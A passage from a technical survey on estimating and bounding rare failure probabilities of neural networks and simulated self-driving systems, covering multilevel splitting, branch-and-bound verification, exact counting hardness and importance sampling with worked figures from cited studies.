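| 3 | −2.5 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | −1.4 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |

The last share is usually not exactly a tenth. If 2,500 of the 10,000 inputs in the sixth round had violated the property, the estimate would have been 0.1⁵ × 0.25, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

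This run evaluates the network about 60 million times: six rounds of 10,000 inputs with 1,000 proposals each. If the inputs in each round were independent, the relative standard error would be about 7%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 190 million samples for the same precision, so splitting reduces the number of evaluations only by a factor of three. The reduction grows quickly for rarer violations. At a violation probability of 10⁻¹⁰, splitting needs ten rounds and 100 million evaluations, while plain Monte Carlo needs about 1.1 trillion samples.

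Another remedy is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that produces more failures and then reweights those inputs. Webb and colleagues decided against it because it works poorly when the network has many inputs.

### Results on the 500 properties

Splitting found a violating input for all 172 properties that have one, and returned zero for the 328 that have none. Plain Monte Carlo with 10¹⁰ samples also returned zero for the 328, but it missed violations for 8 of the 172. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain Monte Carlo.

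Plain Monte Carlo can miss violations, as it did in eight cases here, and still give a correct bound on their probability. By the zero-failure formula, 10¹⁰ samples without a violation support the claim that θ is at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, with 95% confidence, but they do not prove that the property holds. Splitting found violating inputs here. Anyone can run the network on such an input and confirm the violation, so a nonzero estimate proves that the property can fail, even if the estimate is inaccurate.

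The size of the estimates is harder to check. For properties with a violation probability θ above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, plain Monte Carlo gave reliable reference values, and splitting came close to them. For rarer violations, the proofs confirm only that violations exist, and there is no independent measure of how common they are. Thirty repeated runs gave nearly identical estimates, but they could all share the same error.

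One possible shared error comes from the Markov chain. Splitting is correct on average if the scores vary continuously and the inputs in every round are perfect draws from the distribution above the threshold. The draws are imperfect because a copy still resembles its parent after a limited number of moves. Webb and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the settings. When the program kept the top half of the inputs in each round instead of the top tenth, it needed more rounds, and its estimates for rare violations moved further from the reference values. With the top half kept, making more moves per round improved the estimates. Changing the number of inputs between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference.

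### From six inputs to two million parameters

Splitting only needs to run the network forward, so it works with any architecture. Webb and colleagues also used it to test the local robustness of image classifiers, randomly changing each pixel of a single image by up to ε. For networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, 250 moves per round gave acceptable accuracy on MNIST, a set of small handwritten-digit images. The colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which have about four times as many input values, needed more moves.

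The largest test used a DenseNet, an image classifier with about 2 million parameters. Memory limited the program to 300 inputs at a time, and each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes. Plain Monte Carlo needed about an hour for 5 million samples. The two methods agreed wherever plain Monte Carlo found enough violations to compare.

This showed that splitting can run on a network far beyond what the provers of 2018 could handle, but confirmed its accuracy only for fairly common violations. At a violation probability of 10⁻⁶, 5 million samples contain five violations on average, so plain Monte Carlo could not check anything much rarer. With 300 inputs per round, the relative error of a six-round estimate would be about 40% even under ideal conditions. That is accurate enough to tell whether a probability is nearer to 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, but not whether it is just below a legal limit.

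### Why an estimate of zero is not a proof

If a property cannot be violated, the thresholds keep rising but never reach zero, and the program would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore made the program stop and report zero once its estimate falls below a set limit, so a reported zero means only that the estimate fell below that limit. With a limit of 10⁻⁹, for example, a run that multiplies its estimate by 0.1 in each round stops after the tenth round, when the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰.

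Lowering the limit on the violation probability makes the claim stronger but does not make it a proof. In one experiment with MNIST, the limit was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. With ε set to a tenth of the brightness range, each of the 784 pixels can take at least 26 values, so the neighbourhood of one image contains more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ images. A 10⁻¹⁰⁹ share of them could still be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ violating images.

The program can also miss violations that are well above the limit. Suppose the scores form a broad hill that peaks just below zero. Elsewhere, an island covering a millionth of the region has scores above zero, and a wide band of very low scores surrounds it. After the first round, the program rejects every step into the band, and its steps are too small to jump across. It finds the island only if one of the first 10,000 inputs lands there, which happens in about 1% of runs. In the other 99%, it reports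 zero, although θ is 10⁻⁶. If the program were run 30 times, the chance that every run reported zero would be about three in four. Plain Monte Carlo with 10¹⁰ samples would hit the island about 10,000 times.

A zero estimate from plain Monte Carlo, unlike one from splitting, therefore comes with a bound and a confidence level. The agreement on all 328 properties suggests that such islands are uncommon in this small network. Nobody can run the same check on networks too large for provers, where engineers would most want to use splitting.

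Proof and splitting can still complement each other. In the MNIST experiment, Webb and colleagues trained a network to resist small changes and tested it on 50 images. A proof method certified some images as robust, which gave a lower bound on the robust share, and splitting found violations for others, which gave an upper bound. The proof method ran out of memory for larger changes, but splitting still produced estimates. By these estimates, training against changes of up to 0.1 also improved robustness to changes of 0.2, but robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds of training.

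### Guaranteed bounds on the probability

Other methods bound θ with certainty if the input distribution is known. The simplest method uses a prover to show that the network is safe on a single region, so θ is at most the probability that an input falls outside that region.

*Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) develops this approach for ellipsoids, the stretched spheres that describe the spread of a random input. The method needs only the mean and covariance of the inputs, not the full distribution, but the ellipsoid must then be much larger. For five inputs with a Gaussian distribution, the ellipsoid that contains 99.9% of the probability extends about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean. If the engineer knows only the mean and covariance, the ellipsoid must extend about 71 standard deviations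 to guarantee the same probability, and few networks will be safe over a region that large.

A single region also fails as a method if it contains even one violation. Branch and bound avoids this by dividing the input space into many pieces. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, describe a verifier called PV, first released in 2024, that works in this way:

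1. It starts with one box that covers the whole input space, and with the trivial bounds 0 ≤ θ ≤ 1.
2. It selects the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
3. It computes bounds on the network's output over each selected box. If they show that every input in the box is unsafe, it adds the probability of the box to the lower bound. If they show that every input is safe, it subtracts that probability from the upper bound.
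4. It cuts each remaining box in two along one input and returns to step 2. Smaller boxes usually give tighter output bounds.

Suppose the first cuts produce four boxes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The verifier proves the first two safe and the last one unsafe, but cannot decide the third. Then θ lies between 0.1 and 0.3. If the verifier cuts the third box into two halves of equal probability and proves one of them safe, the upper bound falls to 0.2. The interval is as wide as the total probability of the undecided boxes, and the bounds are valid whenever the user stops the program.

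Boetius and colleagues tested PV on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise uncrewed aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, and an output for each of five possible actions. The network recommends the action with the lowest score. The property concerns another aircraft that is far away and much slower. In that situation, "clear of conflict" must never have the highest score, which would rank it as the worst choice. The table shows the share of inputs that violate the property under a uniform distribution:

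| Result | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV's bounds after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| PV's bounds after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| PV's bounds after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact value | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for the exact value | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

PV ran on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. Another program, ProVe_SLR, computed the exact values on more powerful hardware. In a separate test of 125 problems on one ACAS Xu network, PV took 21 seconds on average, while the developers of an older verifier had reported 33 minutes.

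The number of inputs limits the method more than the number of neurons. Boetius and colleagues built a second benchmark from US census data, in which small networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The task was to check whether the network treats men and women alike, which requires bounds on several probabilities. With ten neurons, PV finished in under 30 minutes for up to seven inputs but exceeded the one-hour limit for eight. With four inputs, the running time barely changed even when the network had 10,000 neurons. However, the larger networks did not predict income any better, so they may have learned equally simple rules. A camera image has thousands of inputs, and cutting each just once would produce more boxes than any computer could process.

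The guarantee also has a small gap because PV does not account for rounding errors when it adds up probabilities, although Boetius and colleagues note that an extended version could.

### Placing the cuts near the safety boundary

PV halves its boxes, whereas *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) describes a program that uses samples to choose its cuts. The program samples inputs in an undecided box and keeps mainly those whose outputs lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe. It then fits a regression tree, a simple model that divides a space into boxes with similar values, and cuts where the tree divides the space. This tends to leave large boxes on either side of the boundary, which a prover can settle in one step. Li, Chen and colleagues call these boxes probabilistic hulls. The samples affect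 only where the program cuts, so a poor sample makes the program slower but does not invalidate the bounds.

They assumed Gaussian inputs and compared their program with ProbStar, an older verifier that handles only ReLU networks. The widths below are in percentage points, and the times are for parallel computation:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Layers × neurons | Interval width | Time | ProbStar's width | ProbStar's time |
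|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 9 networks | 5 | 6 × 50 | 1.5–7.6 | 47–386 s | 4.6–12.0 | 145–747 s |
| Rocket lander, 4 problems | 9 | 5 × 20 | 7.9–65 | 13–34 s | 36–83 | 117–225 s |

The new program gave narrower intervals in every case. For the nine ACAS Xu networks, the improvement came from the upper bound on θ, which matters most for safety. ProbStar had the better lower bound for eight of them, so it proved more of the input space unsafe. The results for the rocket-lander network, which controls the descent of a simulated Falcon 9 booster, show how quickly the method weakens with more inputs. In the worst case, the interval covers 65 of the 100 possible percentage points, so it gives almost no information about θ.

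Li and colleagues also report that basic branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any of the nine ACAS Xu networks. Their version always cuts the longest side of a box, while PV normally estimates which cut will tighten the bounds most, so this result does not show that PV would fail. They also chose their own program's settings by trying 250 combinations on one of the nine networks, which may favour it slightly. A fairer test would run both programs with their best settings on the same inputs.

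None of these results comes close to the failure rates that safety engineers require. To prove that θ is at most 10⁻⁶, a verifier must prove the network safe on boxes that contain all but a millionth of the probability. After an hour, PV's best upper bound was 0.29%. Splitting can estimate probabilities millions of times smaller, but without a guarantee.

### What certainty adds to sampling

Boetius and colleagues argue that bounds that hold with certainty are preferable to confidence intervals in high-risk applications. But for network 4,9 in their own benchmark, a million random inputs would contain about 1,500 violations and give a 99.9% confidence interval of roughly 0.14% to 0.16%. That is about eight times narrower than PV's interval after an hour, and a modern computer can run such a small network a million times in seconds. Raising the confidence to 99.9999999% would only about double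 the width.

The usual doubts about sampling hardly apply here, because the distribution is a formula and a program can draw any number of independent inputs from it. The number of samples needed is also the same for every network, regardless of size. The program in *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) needs 12,510 samples to support a safety probability of 99.9% with 99.9% confidence. To estimate the whole distribution of safety margins to within 0.001, it needs 3,800,452.

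Sampling is usually the better choice for a single known distribution, but branch and bound also produces a list of boxes, each with a proof. If the input distribution changes, an engineer can recompute the probability of each box and get new bounds without running the prover again. Samples from the old distribution don't guarantee bounds for the new one, especially if it favours inputs that were rare before.

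### Why exact counting is so hard

Computing the exact values for ACAS Xu took between 4 and 13 hours per network. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, explain why an exact answer takes so long to compute. They treat the inputs as points on a fine grid and ask how many of them violate the property. Dividing that number by the total number of points gives θ for a uniform distribution.

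Deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. Counting all violating inputs is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions to an NP problem. It is at least as hard as the first problem, because the count shows whether there are any violations. Earlier work had shown how to turn any logical formula made of short conditions, such as "A or B or not C", into a network and a property, so that a violating input exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Marzari and colleagues show that this translation matches each satisfying assignment with exactly one violating input. A fast method for counting violations would therefore also count satisfying assignments, a problem for which nobody has found a fast method. Computing θ for more general input distributions is at least as hard, since the uniform distribution is a special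 case.

The exact counter uses a prover to check whether each box contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If it contains both, the counter halves the box and repeats the checks on each half. In a small example with two inputs and a grid of 10,201 points, it finds 8,951 violations, or 87.7%. It took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and did not finish within 24 hours with five inputs.

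Marzari and colleagues therefore added an approximate counter. It cuts the input space in two so that sampled violations fall about equally on both sides, keeps one side at random, and repeats this until the remaining region is small enough to count exactly. Doubling the count once per cut gives an estimate that is correct on average. The program lowers this estimate by 1.4%, repeats the whole procedure 350 times and reports the smallest result as a lower bound on θ. Each lowered estimate has at most a 98.6% chance of exceeding the true value. The reported bound is too high only if all 350 estimates are, and the chance of that is at most 0.986³⁵⁰, or about 0.8%. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound on θ.

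For ACAS Xu, this took about four hours per network and gave intervals 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points wide. On the three networks in the table above, PV reaches a similar width in seconds to minutes, and its bounds hold with certainty. Better bounding methods have made these particular networks easier to handle. The hardness result still holds because it concerns the worst case, and it suggests that no method will be fast for every network.

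### When an attacker chooses the input

All these figures assume that inputs arise by chance, but an attacker would search for a violating input, however improbable it is. Webb and colleagues accept this objection and suggest that in such cases the distance to the nearest violation may matter more than the share of inputs that violate the property.

Their own results show that rarity offers little protection against an attacker. Splitting typically took about 3 seconds to find violations that 10¹⁰ random samples had missed. An attacker with a copy of the network could do the same, but would then have to produce a violating input in the real world. That may be easier than the probability suggests. Suppose the violating inputs of the collision network form a cube that takes up a ten-billionth of a six-dimensional region. Each side of the cube is then about 2% of the range of one input. Someone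 who could set all six inputs to within 2% could trigger the failure every time. If the attacker controlled only one car, and three of the inputs described that car, the other three would still have to fall in the right range by chance. The probability of a failure would then be about one in 100,000, which is 100,000 times higher than if all six inputs were random.

The difference between random noise and an attack is much larger for images. For example, a classifier's score might be a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of equal size. Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out, but an attacker can make every change push the score in the same direction. The largest change an attacker can cause in the score is 96 times the standard deviation of the change caused by random noise. If a wrong answer requires a change of ten standard deviations, random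 noise will cause a wrong answer with a probability below 10⁻²¹, while an attacker needs only about a tenth of the permitted change per pixel. Real networks are not weighted sums, but this calculation illustrates how a classifier can resist noise almost perfectly and still be easy to fool.

It is right to model the inputs as random when the process that produces them does not respond to the network's errors. Sensor noise, rounding and background interference usually meet this condition. So does ordinary traffic, as long as other drivers don't know or care what the network computes. But if one input in a million comes from an attacker who can find violations, the overall violation probability is about one in a million, even if θ for the other inputs is 10⁻¹⁰.

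The condition can also fail without an attacker. Suppose a route planner generates 1,000 possible paths, runs the collision network on each, and picks the fastest one that the network classifies as safe. A path that cuts too close to another car may well be the fastest, so the planner will tend to pick paths that the network has wrongly accepted. If each path has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrongly accepted, the planner's chance of picking such a path could be as high as one in 1,000. The engineer should then estimate the violation probability for the paths the planner selects, not for all the paths it generates.

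If an attacker can choose the inputs, the boxes that branch and bound proves safe are more useful than the probability computed from them. After an hour, PV had proved ACAS Xu network 4,9 safe on boxes that cover 99.71% of the tested input space. A designer could let the aircraft follow the network inside those boxes and switch to a simpler backup rule everywhere else. The property would then hold inside the boxes no matter who chose the input, if the aircraft measured its inputs correctly.

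## Simulated highway crashes: estimating rare failures

Unlike the collision network, which takes six numbers as input, a complete driving system takes a stream of camera images, and the cars around it respond to what it does. Provers cannot handle such a system, and road tests take too long, so engineers test it in simulated traffic, where crashes hurt nobody and many computers can run simulations in parallel. But crashes are also rare in a realistic simulation, so nearly all plain Monte Carlo runs end without one. Importance sampling simulates dangerous situations more often and corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

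O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used this method to test a system that steers from camera images. They rebuilt a 2-kilometre stretch of the I-80 motorway in Emeryville, California, in a video-game engine and put the tested car on it with five others. Like splitting, the method needs no access to the tested system's internals.

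### Building the traffic model

The input distribution D here is a model of ordinary traffic. Each input x contains everything that varies between runs: the starting position, heading and speed of each car, and 404 numbers that determine how the other drivers behave.

O'Kelly and colleagues learned the driving behaviour from NGSim, a public set of highway traffic videos from the US Department of Transportation. They trained one network, the generator, to drive a simulated car and another, the discriminator, to distinguish its driving from the recorded driving. The generator is rewarded when the discriminator classifies its driving as recorded, so it gradually learns to drive like the people in the videos. The researchers trained several generators and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the 404 weights in their last layer. Each run draws a new set of weights from this distribution,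 so the other drivers are more aggressive in some runs than in others.

They assumed simple bell-shaped curves for the starting conditions. Speeds, for example, lie between 10 and 20 metres per second, and values near 15 are the most common.

### What counts as a dangerous event

The safety measure is time to collision, which is the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. At 10 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, it is two seconds. A run counts as dangerous if time to collision is at or below a threshold at any point. For the camera-based system, the thresholds ranged from 0.22 to 0.25 seconds.

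These events only approximate crashes. The program measures distance from the centre of the tested car to the edge of the other vehicle, so the value stays above zero even when the cars touch. In the sample videos, crashes with smallest values of 0.30, 0.42 and 0.56 seconds would not count, while a run with a smallest value of 0.23 seconds and no crash would count at the higher thresholds. Sideswipes produce lower values than front or rear collisions because the side of a car is closer to its centre. The measure also counts events regardless of blame, including situations that no driver could have avoided.

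### The estimator and its weights

As for the collision network, the violation probability is θ = ∫ v(x) D(x) dx, but a violation is now a dangerous run. An engineer can choose any other density Q(x), called the sampler, and multiply and divide by it:

θ = ∫ v(x) [D(x)/Q(x)] Q(x) dx

This is an average over inputs drawn from Q. The ratio w(x) = D(x)/Q(x) is the weight of the input, and the estimate from n runs is

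θ̂ = (1/n) Σ v(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

If the sampler produces a situation 50 times as often as ordinary traffic does, each occurrence has a weight of 1/50. The estimate is correct on average as long as the sampler can produce every dangerous situation that D can. Among such samplers, the choice affects only the variance, which for a single run is ∫ v(x) w(x) D(x) dx − θ². An ideal sampler would produce only dangerous situations, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal θ, and one run would give the exact answer, but building this sampler requires already knowing θ.

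Suppose an aggressive driver appears in one run in 1,000, a tenth of those runs are dangerous, and no other runs are. Then θ is 0.0001. In 10,000 plain runs, an engineer would expect one dangerous run, and the standard error would be as large as θ itself. If the sampler instead includes an aggressive driver in half of all runs, each of those runs has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. About 500 of the 10,000 runs are dangerous, and the estimate is 500 × 0.002 / 10,000, which is again 0.0001. The standard error is 4.4% of θ. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 5.3 million runs to match that.

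The gain depends on the sampler favoring the conditions in which dangerous runs occur. Suppose one calm run in 100,000 is also dangerous. This raises θ by only a tenth, but the sampler has halved the share of calm runs, so each dangerous calm run has a weight of 2, a thousand times the weight of the other dangerous runs. The sampler still produces hundreds of times as many dangerous runs as plain Monte Carlo, but its variance is now only about 5 times lower, compared with 526 times before.

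### How the cross-entropy method finds a sampler

The cross-entropy method searches for a good sampler within a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with different means. Like multilevel splitting, it approaches the rare event in stages:

1. It draws a batch of inputs, at first from D, and runs the simulation on each.
2. It keeps the most dangerous runs, for example the 1% with the lowest time to collision.
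3. It computes the weight D(x)/Q(x) of each run it kept, using the current sampler as Q.
4. It fits a new sampler to the weighted runs and blends it with the old one.
5. It repeats these steps with the new sampler, which produces more dangerous runs, so the most dangerous 1% are now closer to the target.

The fit in step 4 maximises Σ w(xᵢ) log Q(xᵢ) over the retained runs. This is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal sampler for the current threshold and the new sampler. The divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a normal distribution, the new mean is the weighted average of the dangerous inputs. If the trailing cars in three dangerous runs were travelling at 17, 18 and 19 metres per second, with weights of 2, 1 and 1, the new mean would be 17.75 metres per second.

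After the last round, O'Kelly and colleagues pick the sampler whose most dangerous 1% of runs had the lowest times to collision, draw new runs from it and compute θ̂. In these runs, other cars box in the tested car, and the cars behind it drive 20% faster. The other drivers also change lanes and brake hard more often.

### A gain of 2 to 20 times

O'Kelly and colleagues report that their sampler produces 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain Monte Carlo. They compared 50,000 runs of each method on the camera-based system. The table gives dangerous runs per 100,000, with standard errors:

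| Threshold (seconds) | Importance sampling | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
| 0.24 | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

The comparison leaves out the search, which took another 20,000 runs. If plain Monte Carlo had those runs as well, importance sampling would still have a variance about 2.5 to 5 times lower at the 0.22-second threshold. For a second system, which used lidar instead of a camera, the search took 500,000 runs. Using all 600,000 runs for plain Monte Carlo would have given roughly half the standard error of importance sampling at the strictest threshold.

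The gain is modest because the input has so many dimensions. If the components of x are independent, the weight is the product of one ratio per component, and 400 ratios of 1.05 multiply to about 300 million. This problem led Webb and colleagues to choose splitting. O'Kelly and colleagues kept the weights manageable by limiting the sampler to shifts of at most 0.01 in the mean of each of the 404 driver numbers, which also kept the drivers fairly realistic.

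In an earlier paper, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) described each situation with only three numbers: the speed of a car cutting in, its distance and the time to collision. They fitted these to 173,692 lane changes recorded around Ann Arbor, Michigan. To estimate how often the cars came too close, they needed 364 runs with importance sampling and 5,900 without, a factor of 16. Their headline speedup of 2,000 to 20,000 times also counts the ordinary driving between lane changes, which any simulation of lane changes alone would skip.

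### Learning from weaker agents

When a system almost never fails, there are few failures to guide a search for more. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem with a simulated humanoid robot that learned to stand by trial and error. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting enough falls to train a failure predictor would have taken longer than training the robot.

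A network learned to predict the probability of failure f(x) from the starting position x and the stage of the robot's training. It learned from falls that occurred during that training, when earlier versions of the robot were much worse. To find a failure of the final robot, the program draws many starting positions, runs the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the robot falls. Computing f(x) takes almost no computation compared with running an episode. The median search took 33 episodes with the predictor, compared with about 10,000 when retrying starting positions that had led to falls in training.

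The same predictor can guide importance sampling. The program draws a starting position from D and accepts it with probability √f(x), so the weight of an accepted position is proportional to 1/√f(x). The square root minimises the variance if f is accurate, because the outcome also depends on chance events after the start. A position with a 1% risk is ten times as likely to be accepted as one with a 0.01% risk, rather than a hundred times. If f is inaccurate, the estimate is less precise but still correct on average, as long as f is never zero where failures can occur.

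Uesato and colleagues assume that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. But training could remove the common failures and leave a different kind that the earlier agents rarely showed. The predictor would then direct the search to the wrong scenarios.

### Traffic that learns when to be dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues change the behaviour of the surrounding cars during the run instead of only the starting conditions. The cars drive normally almost all the time. At selected moments, a neural network raises the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The run's weight is the probability of all its moves in normal traffic divided by their probability in the test environment.

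The network learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the rewards. A run earns zero if there is no crash and otherwise a penalty that grows with the run's weight, so the average reward is highest when the variance of the estimate is lowest. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in a related task because crashes were too rare to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore used a method they call dense learning, which removes every moment when no crash is close and joins up the rest. In that task, the method discarded 99.3% of the time steps.

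The table compares the results with those for Uesato and colleagues' agents. The first two rows show medians over five agents.

| What the runs had to achieve | Runs with plain sampling | Runs with the method |
|---|---|---|
| First crash into a wall, simulated racing (Uesato) | 1,000 | 5 |
| First fall, humanoid (Uesato) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Crash rate to within 30%, two-lane highway (Feng) | 190 million | 91,000 |
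| Crash rate to within 30%, German roundabout (Feng) | 8.9 million | 3,760 |

Finding one failure is easier than measuring how often failures occur. In the highway simulation, the test environment made crashes about 20,000 times as frequent, but the number of runs needed for the same precision fell only by a factor of 2,100. The 91,000 runs contain about 290 crashes, which give the same precision as 30 crashes in normal traffic because the weights that correct for the test environment differ so much between crashes.

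Feng and colleagues checked the result against 234 million runs in simulated normal traffic. At the crash rate they report, those runs contained about 37 crashes, which is enough to confirm the rate only to within about a third. They also drove a real Lincoln on two test tracks, where its software reacted to virtual cars as if they were on the road.

### When the sampler misses a region of failures

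Importance sampling can give a precise-looking estimate that is far too low. Suppose the strength of a crosswind gust, x, follows a standard normal distribution, with positive values for wind from the left. A car leaves its lane if x is above 4 or below −3.5. These events have probabilities of 0.000032 and 0.000233, so the probability of leaving the lane, θ, is about 0.000264.

If an engineer knows only about the gusts from the left, and so draws x from a normal distribution centred on 4, about half of the 10,000 runs fail. The estimate is about 0.000032, with a measured standard error of about 2%, but the true probability is eight times as high. A million runs would reduce the measured error to 0.2% and leave the estimate just as wrong, because this sampler produces a gust below −3.5 only about once in 30 trillion runs. Such a gust would have a weight of several billion, so the estimator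 is still correct on average, but almost every estimate is too low.

With 10,000 plain runs, the engineer would expect between two and three failures, so the estimate would have a wide confidence interval.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this can happen for a similar problem with two tails. As failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error measured from the runs stays moderate with high probability. They also tested a problem with two inputs and two main failure regions. A cross-entropy search with a single normal distribution found only one of the regions and underestimated the probability by about 50%, usually with a reported relative error below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30–40% too low. The cross-entropy search worked well with a mixture of two normal distributions,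 but an engineer may not know how many failure regions there are.

The highway results may show signs of the same problem. All four importance-sampling estimates for the camera-based system are below the plain ones, and at 0.24 seconds the gap is 2.5 standard errors. The four thresholds share most of their runs, so one chance deviation could explain all four gaps. But the standard error quadruples between 0.24 and 0.25 seconds. If O'Kelly and colleagues computed it in the usual way, at least one of the added runs must have had a weight above 3, which means the sampler produces that kind of situation less than a third as often as ordinary traffic does. There may be more such situations that never appeared in the 50,000 runs.

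Feng and colleagues also underestimated the crash rate when they collected training data with the same test environment that they were training, even though crashes became more frequent. They avoided the underestimate by collecting the data with a separate, fixed environment.

### A guarantee that allows for missed regions

One precaution is to draw some of the runs from D itself. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α from a distribution aimed at suspected failures and the rest from D. No situation can then be much rarer in the test than in D, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1−α). With a limit on the weights, they can give an upper bound that holds for any number of runs n with confidence 1−δ:

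B = θ̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1))

Here V is the variance of the weighted results in the sample. The last term allows for failures that the sample may have missed, so the bound is valid even if the engineer focused the sampling on the wrong region. In the crosswind example, with half of the 10,000 runs drawn from D and no gust below −3.5 in the sample, the bound is about 0.0018. This is safe, though nearly seven times the true probability.

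Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a cruise-control system and a simulated drone. For the drone, a million runs gave an upper bound of 0.0138 on the failure probability, while the usual binomial calculation gave 0.0143. The true value was about 0.0137. Both systems failed in roughly one run in 100, so the tests do not show a benefit for rare failures. At 95% confidence, the bound's last term is at least 8.6/n for n runs, so an engineer would need at least 8.6 million runs to support a claim of one failure in a million. A plain test with no failures needs 3 million.

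A better formula could reduce the 8.6 but could not remove the problem, because a sampler that draws some situations more often has to draw others less often. If failures could be anywhere, the sampler may draw from a failure region of probability p no more often than D does, and finding a failure there will take about 1/p runs. To certify a much lower probability, the engineer has to assume something about where failures can lie.

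### An upper bound from the shape of the failure set

Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, the method of Arief and colleagues, relies on such an assumption, called orthogonal monotonicity. If a situation leads to failure, so must every situation at least as extreme in all its inputs. Suppose the inputs are how hard the car ahead brakes and how slippery the road is. If the tested car stops safely behind a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared on a wet road, it must also stop safely when the braking is gentler and the road is drier. One safe run therefore rules out failures in a rectangle of less extreme situations.

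The method uses this in two stages:

1. It runs the simulator on a set of situations, which can come from a cross-entropy search, and draws the rectangle for every safe run. All failures must lie outside these rectangles. It then trains a neural network to separate safe runs from failures and adjusts the network's threshold until everything that it classifies as safe lies inside the rectangles. The remaining area is an outer approximation, a set that contains every failure and some safe situations as well.
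2. It finds the most probable points in the different parts of this set and centres a normal distribution on each. Importance sampling from the mixture then estimates the probability of the whole set.

Because the outer set contains all the failures, its probability is an upper bound on θ. The estimate of that probability still has sampling error, but the second stage uses the classifier instead of the simulator, so extra samples take little compute. The search is reliable because the classifier is a known formula, so an optimisation program can find all the relevant points. If the first stage produced poor samples, the outer set is larger and the bound is looser but still valid.

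In the problem with two failure regions, the method started from the same flawed cross-entropy samples and still gave valid upper bounds, even for probabilities near 10⁻²⁴. The rectangles alone, without the neural network, also gave valid bounds, but these were up to a hundred times looser. In a second test, a car followed a human driver for a minute, and the driver's acceleration changed at random every four seconds. Arief and colleagues estimate that checking whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ would take about 400 seconds with their method and 3.7 months with plain Monte Carlo. They could not check the bounds from this test directly because the true crash rate is unknown.

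The assumption is plausible when one car follows another, but it often fails in other situations. A car may hit a pedestrian who crosses at walking pace and miss one who runs, because the runner has already reached the other side. A neural network may also fail on a moderately dark image and succeed on a darker one. Arief and colleagues say even their car-following test is only close to monotone, and the following car in that test uses a simple formula instead of a trained network. The method also requires a known input distribution. The original version assumes normal distributions, and *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends it to others whose extreme values are similarly rare.

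### Errors that more runs do not reduce

All these methods estimate the failure probability in simulated traffic. The error relative to real traffic has two parts:

θ̂ − θ_real = (θ̂ − θ_model) + (θ_model − θ_real)

The first part is sampling error, which shrinks with more runs or a better sampler. The second is error in the traffic model, which more runs do not reduce. If real traffic is five times as dangerous as the simulated traffic, a larger simulation only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong crash rate. The standard errors and guarantees above cover only sampling error.

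O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their probability is meaningful only if the traffic model can be estimated well. Their videos show only human drivers, who may behave differently around a driverless car. Earlier researchers had checked this kind of driver model against recorded speeds, lane changes, hard braking and other measures. But the recordings contain the least information about unusual behaviour, which most crashes require.

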